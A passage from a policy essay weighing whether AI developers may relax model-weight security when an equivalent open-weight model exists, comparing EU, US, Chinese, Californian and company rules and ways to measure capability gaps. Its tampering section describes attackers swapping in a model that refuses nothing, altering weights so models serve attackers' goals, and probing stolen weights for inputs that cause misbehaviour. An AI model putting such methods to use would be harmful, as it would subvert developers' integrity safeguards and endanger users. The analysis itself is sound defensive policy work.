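- what benefits there are, if any, in keeping its models or developing better ones
- what it has done to make the public aware of the risks and to encourage regulation

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve it too. Anthropic doesn't define "major role", so a company under commercial pressure could easily persuade itself that the comparison with competitors played only a minor one.

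The procedure covers decisions to go ahead with developing or deploying AI, and doesn't mention lowering security. Anthropic separately promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, so the procedure would matter most for models that need stronger ones. For instance, Anthropic thinks a model that crosses its threshold for novel weapons probably needs about SL4 security to be safe. The company could still keep such a model at ASL-3 and argue that competitors' models were just as dangerous and no better protected. It would then be declining to raise security, which is easier to do unnoticed than lowering it.

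Readers of a Risk Report would have some means of checking the argument. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to what already exists. It can leave sensitive material out of the public version but must disclose each omission. Outside review is required only when a report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research and leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases.

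Other developers' behaviour can also lead Anthropic to strengthen its protections. Anthropic promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development if necessary, if it has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lasts only while Anthropic thinks it has a significant lead, so an open-weight model of the same ability would presumably end it. If instead every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their protections.

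Anthropic also describes a case where security could safely be lower because other developers are careful. It recommends about SL4 for models that automate AI research, to protect against the strongest plausible thieves outside any credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside such a regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights. This is a much more comfortable reason to relax security than the one in the old footnote, but it depends on a regime that doesn't exist yet.

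### How the provisions compare

| Provision | Trigger | Test of equivalence | Who decides | Protection that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | A better model is available to download | "Inferior" capabilities, with no definition | The developer, subject to the AI Office | None under Commitment 6, but the AI Act's general duty still applies |
| US export rule (not enforced) | A published model used more training computation | Number of operations | Nobody, since the threshold moved by itself | The developer's own security, with no export control |
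| China's draft | The technology is already public | Apparently the same technology, not an equal one | Presumably Chinese officials | The developer's own security, with no export control |
| Google | Similar public models are less secure, or similar models have no better security | "Not meaningfully different" or "similar" | A governance body within Google | Whatever Google considers adequate |
| OpenAI | Another developer crosses a threshold without comparable safeguards | Same threshold, and no meaningful rise in severe risk | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its safety group and overseen by a board committee | More than the other developer has |
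| Anthropic, 2025 | Another developer crosses or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Same threshold | The board, after consulting the Trust | No stated minimum |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead | Comparison with competitors' models and protections | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus board and Trust if it plays a major role | ASL-3 |

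These laws and policies would have different results for a developer whose model needs SL3 and is exactly as dangerous as one that anyone can download. The EU Code would still hold the developer to its security commitment, because the model isn't inferior to the public one. The American rule might or might not have exempted the developer, depending on how much computation each model had used. The Chinese draft probably wouldn't exempt it. Google's framework would allow it to relax security, and so would Anthropic's 2025 footnote if the public model posed a serious enough risk. OpenAI's framework would too, if the clause covers weight security and relaxing it didn't add meaningfully to severe risk. Anthropic's current policy would keep the developer at ASL-3.

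The provisions that apply automatically are mostly stricter about what qualifies than those that leave the decision to a company. This makes some sense, because a rule that nobody has to approve needs a narrow test to avoid exempting models that it shouldn't. A company can look at the details of a case, but it also saves money and time if it concludes that relaxing is safe. OpenAI's conditions and Anthropic's approval procedure partly address that conflict of interest. Google's clauses do less, since they set no minimum and don't require the company to tell anyone.

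### Public weights and poorly guarded ones

The companies' clauses tend not to distinguish between an equally dangerous model being public and another company having one but protecting it badly. The second situation is a much weaker reason to relax security, though either might seem to make strong security pointless.

The earlier example shows why. SL3 cost 3 units and cut the chance of theft from 30% to 20%. A theft could do 100 units of harm, so SL3 was worth 10 units if no comparable model existed elsewhere, but nothing if an equal model was already public.

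Now suppose the equal model is closed, but its developer protects it so badly that it has a 40% chance of being stolen. Assume the two thefts are independent and that stealing a second, equally dangerous model adds no harm. The chance that somebody steals at least one of the models is 58% if the first developer stays at SL2 and 52% if it moves to SL3. SL3 is therefore worth 6 units, still twice its cost. The first developer should give up SL3 only if the other company's chance of theft exceeds 70%.

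The thefts may well not be independent. A thief skilled enough to rob the better-protected company could probably rob the other one too. If every such thief would have taken the other model anyway, SL3 at the first company prevents nothing and is worth 0, as if the model were public. The true value is probably between 0 and 6, depending on who the thieves are and what they want. A state that wants a particular company's weights for commercial reasons won't be satisfied with a competitor's.

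Evidence about other companies' security is also harder to get, because they keep most of the details secret, while anybody can check whether a model is available to download. OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation, which would be easy to get for an open-weight release and very hard to get for a competitor's closed model. Google sets no standard of proof for comparing its security with other companies'.

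Finally, a company can fix poor security. If it does, a developer that relaxed its own security in response has to tighten it again, and somebody may have stolen its weights in the meantime. Published weights stay published, so a decision based on them is less likely to need reversing. This makes the EU and American rules' focus on downloadable models easier to defend than a clause triggered by a competitor's weak security. For a closed competitor, the most useful safeguard in any of the policies is OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than the competitor, because this at least stops two companies from taking turns to undercut each other.

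### Whether anyone has used them

No developer seems to have publicly invoked any of these provisions to lower its weight security. Nobody could have relied on the American exemption in practice, because officials never enforced the rule that contained it. China's exemption is still a draft.

How much the others' silence reveals depends on what they must disclose. OpenAI would have to acknowledge an adjustment, so if it has kept to its framework, it probably hasn't made one. Anthropic would have to discuss its reliance on marginal risk in a Risk Report, though it could leave parts out of the public version. Google could have adjusted a level without telling anyone. Signatories of the EU Code send their detailed reports to the AI Office and, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, publish summaries only "as necessary". One of them could therefore be using the exemption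 for an old model without the public knowing.

Companies have changed their security requirements for reasons other than the availability of public models. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard so that it no longer covered protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question depended little on such people stealing the weights, and did not mention public models.

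## The case for a fixed minimum of protection

Under a fixed minimum, the developer in the running example would keep SL3 even after somebody released the weights of an equally dangerous model. Supporters can accept that theft of the developer's current model would then do little extra harm. They still want SL3 because it protects the next model, makes the current one harder to alter, guards other secrets on the same systems and limits the damage if the developer has misjudged the public model. In the earlier arithmetic, SL3 cost 3 units and was worth nothing against theft once an equal model was public, so these other benefits would have to be worth at least 3 units.

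### The next model

A developer whose models are level with open-weight models today may have a more capable one in six months. The same staff, networks and data centres will then have to protect it. If the developer has let their security slip to SL2, it may not be able to get back to SL3 in time.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study that introduced the five levels, lists eight urgent measures, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access. Nevo and colleagues thought a company that prioritized these measures could complete most of them within about a year. The measures needed against the most capable states include special hardware that runs a model without exposing its weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research. These might take far longer, and the study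 gives five years as an example.

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, started work in March 2025. By 2028 or 2029, it wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, though it doesn't expect them to operate at that level from then on. Switching that quickly is possible only if the buildings, chips and trained staff already exist. Chips are especially slow to prepare because their security features take years to develop, and a company has to approach the chip makers while they are still designing the product. IFP, a think tank in Washington, expects the US government's share of the preparation to need two to three years of coordination between agencies.

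Most companies probably need much stronger security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and notes that some developers have made no public security commitments. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on SL4.

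New models arrive much faster than this. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and by 10 February 2026 it was discussing test results for two successors, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. That is about one new model every four and a half months.

| Work | Time | New models in that time, at Anthropic's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 controls, from published plan to activation | 7 months, with many controls already in place at the start | 1 or 2 |
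| Most of RAND's urgent measures | About 1 year | 2 or 3 |
| SL5, on the Task Force's schedule | About 3 to 5 years | 8 to 13 |
| Measures against the most capable states, in RAND's example | 5 years | 13 |

The last column overstates the problem, because most new models don't cross a new capability threshold. But a company can't be sure in advance which will. In the October 2026 update of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It recommends roughly SL4 for such models. Its main programme for hardening its internal systems isn't due until July 2027, and the goal is to finish "a strong majority" of the planned improvements. Anthropic expects to meet most of its roadmap goals before it has such a model, but it doesn't list the hardening programme among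 them.

Anthropic's research on extreme security also fell behind schedule. In April 2026 the company planned a six-week inventory of what isolated networks and similar measures would require. In May it moved the deadline from the middle of that month to the end of September so that the same people could work on general hardening, according to *Previous goals*, its archive of earlier versions of the roadmap. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had finished the inventory and built prototype environments to measure how much such security slows people down, but it had done little on physical security. It now plans to run some models for users in isolated environments "in the near future", so it may have been too pessimistic in May.

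A developer that dismantles SL3 can lose more than it saves. Suppose the figures in the running example are yearly, so SL3 costs 3 units a year and reduces the yearly chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The developer drops to SL2, finishes a much better model five months later and needs a year to restore SL3. Even if it starts rebuilding immediately, the new model spends seven months at SL2, which raises the chance of theft by about 6 points. If theft of the new model would add 100 units of harm, the expected loss is about 6 units, against a saving of 3 before any cost of rebuilding. If theft would add only 20 units, because the public models are close behind, the expected loss is just over 1 unit and the developer comes out ahead. The argument from future models is therefore much stronger for a developer that expects to be well ahead of the public models than for one that expects to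 stay level with them.

### Exempting old models one at a time

One reply is that a developer can keep its SL3 systems for the models that need them and apply lighter rules to old models that don't.

The standards allow protection to vary by model. RAND expects that developers may eventually choose security measures based on each model's assessed risk, possibly with strong protection as the default for models not yet assessed. Nevo and colleagues also list the availability of comparable capabilities elsewhere as a factor in choosing a security level. The SL5 draft applies its strictest rules only to "covered models", which each organisation designates for itself.

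Most security measures aren't specific to any one model. Only four of the 17 kinds of control in Anthropic's October 2024 plan for ASL-3 mention weights: approval for access to the weights, research tools that avoid direct contact with them, monitoring of who uses them, and decoys. The other 13 cover things like staff computers, outside software, cloud settings, activity logs and the company's premises. A company can't, for example, restrict what runs on an employee's laptop only while that employee is working on a secret model.

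That is why relaxing protection for one old model saves little money. It might still save researchers a fair amount of time, because having to get approval for access is one of the rules they notice most.

The company would also have to decide where to keep the exempt model. If it stays on the protected systems under looser rules, more people and more software will have access to those systems. If it moves elsewhere, the company has a second set of systems to maintain, and an intruder who breaks into them may find passwords or connections that lead to the protected ones. Attackers often start with something nobody thought worth protecting. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which began with outdated media software on an employee's personal computer.

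Exemptions seem safest for models that the company has retired or moved to separate servers that share no login accounts with the protected systems. If exemptions are limited to these models, the need to protect future models is a poor reason to keep every SL3 rule on every old model. It is still a good reason to keep SL3 itself, and for a company that expects to take the lead to start building it early.

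### Tampering

Weight security aims to keep weights secret and to protect their integrity, which means preventing anyone from altering them without permission. A public equivalent makes secrecy less valuable but doesn't reduce the need for integrity, because customers still rely on the developer's own copy.

An intruder replaced Prime Intellect's DeepSeek model with one that refused almost nothing. The intruder had no reason to steal the original, since anyone could download it, but customers were sending their questions to the company's copy, so the replacement model answered them.

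An attacker who tampers with a model could do worse things than remove its refusals. Anthropic worries that very sophisticated attackers might one day change its models after training, either to sabotage its work or to make the models serve the attackers' own goals. Anthropic's developers increasingly use its models to write important code, and Anthropic warns in its policy that a model used inside an AI company could influence how the company trains and tests later models. The harm from tampering depends on how many people rely on a model and what they use it for, and a model no more capable than open-weight ones can still have millions of users.

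RAND's levels are an imperfect guide here because the study covers only theft and copying, not integrity. Some of its measures also protect integrity, but others don't. The table compares measures from RAND, the SL5 draft and Anthropic.

| Measure | Helps against theft | Helps against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| More than one person must approve access to the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Only tested and signed code may use the weights | Yes | Yes |
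| Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Yes | No |
| Shielding against electronic eavesdropping | Yes | Mostly no |
| Frequent comparison of systems with a trusted baseline | Somewhat | Yes |
| Checks that answers come from the right weights | No | Yes |
| Screening outside training data for planted material | No | Yes |

RAND's SL3 adds approval by several people and frequent comparison with a baseline, both useful defences against tampering. A developer that simply dropped from SL3 to SL2 could therefore lose both, along with the measures it wanted to remove.

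Supporters of relaxation can correctly answer that they never proposed giving up integrity. A developer could let researchers read and copy the old model's weights freely while still requiring two people to approve any change to the copy that customers use. The SL5 draft makes a similar distinction, basing a site's building standards on whether the developer is mainly worried about theft of weights and encryption keys or also about sabotage.

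Anthropic has also built a prototype tool that protects integrity without relying on secrecy, by checking that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began attaching digital signatures to all text that passes to and from models inside the company, which has already caught one rare, harmless fault. The tool wouldn't help if somebody had corrupted the model during training, because the outputs would still come from the expected weights. The SL5 draft calls for developers to screen outside data for such attacks but acknowledges that nobody can yet detect them reliably.

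Secrecy also contributes a little to integrity. A thief with an exact copy of a model can search privately for inputs that make it misbehave, then use them on the version customers rely on. A public model of equal ability is less useful for this, since an input that works on one model may fail on another. This seems a reason to keep some secrecy for models that do sensitive work, but hardly enough to justify SL3 for all models.

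So the integrity argument limits how a developer can relax security and reduces the savings, but doesn't rule out relaxation. It mostly shows that moving down one level on RAND's scale is a crude way to relax security.

### Other secrets on the same systems

An intruder who reaches the weights may also reach the company's training methods, its unreleased models and its customers' data. None of these become public when another developer releases an equivalent model.

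Training methods are probably the most important, because a thief could use them to build something better than the model that is already public. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that losing them could erode a company's technological lead and, in some cases, make dangerous capabilities easier to develop. It identifies 44 ways to steal them and proposes a separate five-level security scale for protecting them. The SL5 draft also calls for protecting research and software that could help an adversary match a company's models.

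Supporters of relaxation can point to the separate scale and reply that if training methods need strong protection, the company should protect them directly. Strict control of an old weight file does little to stop an engineer from describing a technique in conversation. But the two kinds of protection overlap considerably. Anthropic's plan uses the same clearance levels and compartments for training techniques as for other sensitive assets, and its monitoring covers valuable intellectual property as well as weights. This overlap is another reason to keep the 13 shared controls, but it has little bearing on the four that deal with weights.

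Some unreleased models are versions of a released model that developers use for testing and haven't trained to refuse dangerous requests. Stealing one would save a thief the trouble of removing the refusals, but if an equally capable public model exists, people can already download a version of it that doesn't refuse. The rest are still in training. The case for relaxing security doesn't cover them, because a company can't claim that a model it hasn't tested has a public equivalent.

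The need to protect customer data doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is. Anthropic promises many customers that it won't retain their data, but says that doing this for everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. It therefore has to store some conversations, which an intruder could read. Rivals could also use the model's answers in those conversations for distillation, which is partly why the SL5 draft counts a model's inputs and outputs among a company's critical assets. But a company can store conversations on different machines from the weights, and if it does this properly, relaxing the rules for an old weight file shouldn't expose them.

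### If the developer is wrong

Before relaxing security, a developer has to judge whether the public model is as dangerous as its own, and it may be wrong. Keeping SL3 unnecessarily wastes some money and research time, but the developer can stop whenever it likes. If it drops SL3 when the protection is still needed, somebody may steal the weights, and the developer can't get them back.

The running example gives a rough idea of how sure the developer needs to be. If the two models really are equal, SL3 costs 3 units a year and brings nothing. If the developer is wrong, SL3 prevents a tenth of whatever harm a theft would add. Keeping SL3 for another year is worthwhile if:

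chance of being wrong × 10% × harm that theft would add if wrong > 3

If theft would add 100 units of harm, the developer should keep SL3 only when it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that it has misjudged the public model. If theft would add 1,000 units, a 3% chance is enough. For the worst harms, a developer would therefore have to be about 97% sure of its judgment before relaxing security, and that confidence is hard to reach with today's tests.

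Irreversibility adds little further reason for caution, because the formula mostly includes it already. The harm figure should cover everything the thief will ever do with the stolen model, including harm done after the developer has noticed its mistake. Money spent on needless security can't be recovered either, but the developer can decide to stop spending it, while a thief can go on using the weights.

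The formula leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence. Suppose a theft would add 1,000 units of harm if the developer is wrong, the chance of that is 10%, and outside experts could settle the question in six months. Keeping SL3 until then costs 1.5 units. Relaxing immediately would raise the chance of theft over those six months by about 5 points, for an expected loss of 5 units, so the developer should wait. If theft would add only 100 units, the expected loss is 0.5 units, which is less than the cost of waiting, and the developer should relax security immediately.

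How fast the developer can correct a mistake also matters. Suppose it discovers after a month that it shouldn't have relaxed security. If its SL3 systems are still running, it can move the model back to them within days, and the lapse adds about 1 percentage point to the chance of theft. If it has dismantled them and needs a year to rebuild, the weights spend 13 months at SL2, which adds about 11 points. Somebody also has to find and delete any copies that staff made in the meantime.

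But the cost of security is certain and recurs every year, while the theft may never happen. At 3 units a year, ten years of SL3 costs 30 units. Over those ten years, public models will improve until nobody could seriously think the old closed model was more dangerous. The chance of being wrong then falls close to zero, and so does the value of SL3 for that model. The argument from unequal errors therefore supports a delay in relaxing security, or a requirement that the public model be clearly better and not just equal, but it doesn't support protecting the same file at SL3 forever.

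### What Anthropic has promised

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, contains the clearest example of a fixed minimum in company policy. For models that cross its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. It may replace specific measures only with ones that are at least as robust. The promise doesn't depend on what competitors do, and it has no exemption for models with a public equivalent.

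Anthropic's reasons don't fit the promise perfectly. When in May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 security covers, it said the danger it had in mind for these weapons involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft. But releasing an equivalent model with open weights also gives large numbers of people that access. If mass access is the main danger, keeping a closed model's weights secret does little good once an equivalent model is public.

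A recommendation in the same policy is also less strict than the promise. Anthropic thinks every leading developer should be able to argue that theft of its weights won't make individuals or small teams "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't specify a baseline for this threshold. A developer could choose a world where people have only the public models as the baseline, and conclude that theft makes no significant difference. Anthropic's promise about its own ASL-3 protections doesn't allow that argument.

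The promise has limits. In the roadmap, Anthropic says it will maintain these protections "for relevant models" but doesn't say whether a retired model counts. It describes the weights as highly protected against most attackers, and says it can't guarantee how well the protections will work against future ones. The company can also change the policy, although it has to publish the new version and record what changed. Even so, a developer that has to rewrite a public policy to relax protections is more constrained than one that can interpret an existing clause in private.

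The policy also makes it easier to add protections than to remove them. If a competitor introduces a much better protection that Anthropic could match at no greater cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so. It does not promise to relax its own protections when a competitor does.

### California's law

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 operations. The framework must describe the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

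SB 53 doesn't define "unreleased". The term most naturally refers to weights the developer hasn't published, including those of a model that customers use over the internet. If it covered only models that aren't on the market yet, a developer wouldn't have to describe how it protects the weights of the models it sells, and it's hard to see why lawmakers would have wanted that.

Nothing in the law's definitions or in the duties it places on developers exempts a model because an equivalent is public. The closest thing is an exclusion in the definition of catastrophic risk for information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). Under this exclusion, a closed model's instructions don't count as a catastrophic risk if they repeat a published textbook, but they still can if the only other source is a model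 that anyone can download. Lawmakers considered the case where dangerous information is already public and decided not to count other AI models as public sources.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model would "materially contribute" to the harm. A developer could also argue that its model doesn't do so when a criminal could have used a public one instead, but this argument looks weak if the criminal did in fact use the developer's model.

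SB 53 requires a developer to describe its security practices and follow them, but it doesn't set a minimum level of security. A company could write an exemption into its framework for capabilities already public in open weights, and the law wouldn't obviously stop it. A company that adds this exemption to an existing framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, as with any material change. But using an exemption that is already there may not count as a change, so a company with a flexible clause like Google's might not have to announce that it had lowered its security.

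The reporting rules have a similar gap. Developers must report certain serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Stealing a model's weights, or accessing or changing them without authorisation, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A theft that hasn't hurt anyone yet isn't reportable on that ground, even though a thief may wait months before using the model.

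The law could also stop covering some older models as the technology advances. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that they still apply to models at the frontier. If lawmakers raised the limit of 10^26 operations, the law would no longer cover models below the new limit, even if nobody had released an equivalent. In the law's opening findings, the legislature warns that models behind the frontier may also pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that California may then need further legislation.

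## When an open-weight model counts as equivalent

Any decision to relax security depends on comparing a closed model with a public one. In the running example, the two were assumed to be equally capable in the ways that matter for harm. A real developer has to find out whether they are, and the answer can depend on what the developer measures.

### Computation, general scores and dangerous abilities

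Training computation, which the American export rule used, is easy to compare but a poor guide to ability. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. It estimates 86 times as many, 5 × 10^26, for xAI's closed model Grok 4, though it labels that figure speculative. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and Grok 4 scores 147 on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale.

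Grok 4 is about six months older than Kimi K2.5, which explains part of this, since developers keep getting more ability out of the same computation. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about five times as much computation to train as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scores more than 20 points lower. Under the export rule, Grok 4 would have counted as far beyond Kimi K2.5.

A general score is better because it at least measures what models can do, but it can still hide large differences in the abilities that matter for security. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, covers a Chinese model that was probably the best open-weight model when it came out that June. It compares GLM-5.2 with several closed models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

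| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 (open) | Opus 4.8 (closed) | Mythos Preview (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91 | 91 | 93 |
| School competition maths | 99 | 97 | 100 |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 42 | 61 | 80 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39 | 48 | 66 |
| Writing attack code for a browser engine | 21 | 38 | 57 |

GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8 on the science and maths questions, where all three models score so close to full marks that the tests barely separate them. On attack code, GLM-5.2 scores little more than half as much as Opus 4.8. Someone who averaged many tests like the science and maths ones would conclude that the models were almost equal.

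The case for relaxing security depends on the third measure, ability in each dangerous domain, because a thief would do harm with particular abilities rather than a high average score. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which GLM's developer Z.ai helped write, also uses "capabilities in risk-relevant domains" to determine which open models need special attention.

This is harder to measure because even a single domain involves several skills. Z.ai released a successor, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the model beat the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of work on real-world security flaws, but did worse than Western models on other security tests. The security firm Irregular later tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least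 once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A developer that looked only at CyberGym might conclude that open models had caught up in hacking.

Two models also aren't equivalent just because both have crossed the same threshold. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) concludes that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is good at building complete attacks on its own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an example in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet shipped to users. This ability is public, but a closed model could still succeed more often or against harder targets.

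### One public model or several

The strict test of equivalence is that a single public model equals or beats the closed model in every relevant domain. A domain is relevant if the closed model's ability in it is a reason for the stronger security. A looser test requires only that some public model equal or beat the closed model in each relevant domain, even if no single public model does so in all of them.

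Invented scores show the difference:

| Model | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 60 | 80 |
| Open model A | 70 | 60 |
| Open model B | 40 | 85 |

The closed model passes the loose test because A beats it in biology and B beats it in hacking. It fails the strict test because neither A nor B matches it in both.

The loose test seems at first to fit the purpose of security better. Anyone can download both A and B. A group that wants help with a pathogen can use A, and a gang that wants to break into banks can use B, so neither gains much by stealing the closed model. The closed model would be more useful only for a plan that needs both abilities, such as breaking into a laboratory's computers and making sense of the research stored there. Even then, the attacker could use B for the hacking and A to interpret the files. A single model would probably work more smoothly, but it's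 hard to say by how much.

Measurement error is a better reason to prefer the strict test. Suppose ten public models have true scores 5 points below the closed model's in both domains, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. Assume the errors are independent and the closed model's scores are exact. In either domain, a given public model has an 11% chance of appearing to match the closed one, and there is a 67% chance that at least one of the ten does. The closed model would therefore wrongly pass the loose test about 45% of the time, since different public models can appear to match it in each domain. It would wrongly pass the strict test only about 11% of the time, because the same public model would have to appear to match it in both.

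That is still a high error rate for a decision that may let someone steal the weights. If the developer also required the public model to lead by at least 4 points in both domains, the error rate would fall below 1%. The loose test describes the added harm fairly well when scores are accurate, but the strict test, preferably with a margin, is safer with the scores developers actually have.

The EU Code's wording, "at least one model", supports the strict reading because it compares the closed model with a single public one. The Code is slightly stricter than that reading, since it doesn't exempt a closed model that only equals the public one. Google's clause refers to "other publicly available models", and the plural leaves more room for the loose test.

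If "inferior" meant inferior on average, the Code could exempt a model that it shouldn't. The closed model in the example averages 70, higher than A (65) and B (62.5). But an open model that scored 45 in biology and 100 in hacking would average 72.5. The closed model would count as inferior and lose its protection, even though it would still be much more useful to a thief who wanted help with biology.

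The choice of relevant domains can matter as much as the choice of test. Suppose stronger security is necessary only for models that score at least 65 in biology or 75 in hacking. The closed model's 60 in biology then doesn't justify extra protection, so only hacking counts and B alone satisfies the strict test. This is a reasonable way to apply the test, but a developer should choose the domains before it sees the scores. Otherwise it could drop any domain that kept an open model from passing.

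### How far behind open models are

The capability gap is the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka (2026) measured it in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight release, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counted the days between the two. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

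Epoch AI measures hacking ability with a separate index, the Cyber ECI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models on that index, matching the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), used two kinds of hacking test. Models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. They also attacked simulated networks, including a company network that took 32 steps to breach, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead estimates the gap from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its result is close to Epoch AI's.

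| Who measured it | Open model | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | The best available | Long tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 months |
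| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, long attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka's and Barry's figures together suggest that open models lag about twice as far in hacking as in general capability. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, so the difference may come more from the tests than from the models.

The figures differ partly because people count from different dates. The gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day until 3 December because no better open-weight model appeared. The figures also depend on which open model is measured. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), while Epoch AI's four-month average follows whichever open model is best at the time.

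Public tests also seem to make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones but only 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, because its questions circulate online. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private.

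Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, and a thief could have taken its weights as soon as Anthropic had trained it. The measured gap is too short for judging weight security because the relevant gap starts when training ends, and outsiders rarely know that date.

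A gap in months also doesn't directly measure the difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a gap of 4.4 months means closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If the length doubled every two months, the same gap would mean tasks more than four times as long. In April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its figures don't predict how soon open models will match those models.

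Small differences in score may not reflect real differences in capability. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 a score of 158, with a plausible range of 155 to 166, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 a score of 152, with a range of 148 to 159. The ranges overlap even though the models are 6.6 points apart, which is most of the average 8-point gap between closed and open models. Some of the error probably moves both scores in the same direction, which would make the comparison more reliable than the overlap suggests. But a developer whose model trails a public one by a point or two can't be confident that it is behind.

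### Biology

The evidence is less precise for help with biological weapons, the danger that prompted Anthropic's ASL-3 promise. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and recorded how often and in how much detail it answered, but not whether the answers were right. The test shows that GLM-5.2 answers such questions more readily than American models, but it provides little evidence of the model's knowledge of biology. CAISI's general science questions include some biology, but a model can do well on an exam without being able to guide a novice through laboratory work.

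A developer can't fill this gap with results from hacking tests. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its tests, and biology might differ because developers can leave dangerous biology out of the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies which found that this greatly reduces what a model knows about the subject, though one attempt on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss didn't work. An open model could therefore equal a closed one in general and in hacking but be much weaker in biology. If the closed model's developer had done the filtering instead, the closed model would be weaker in biology and would qualify for relaxed security sooner.

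### Which models would pass

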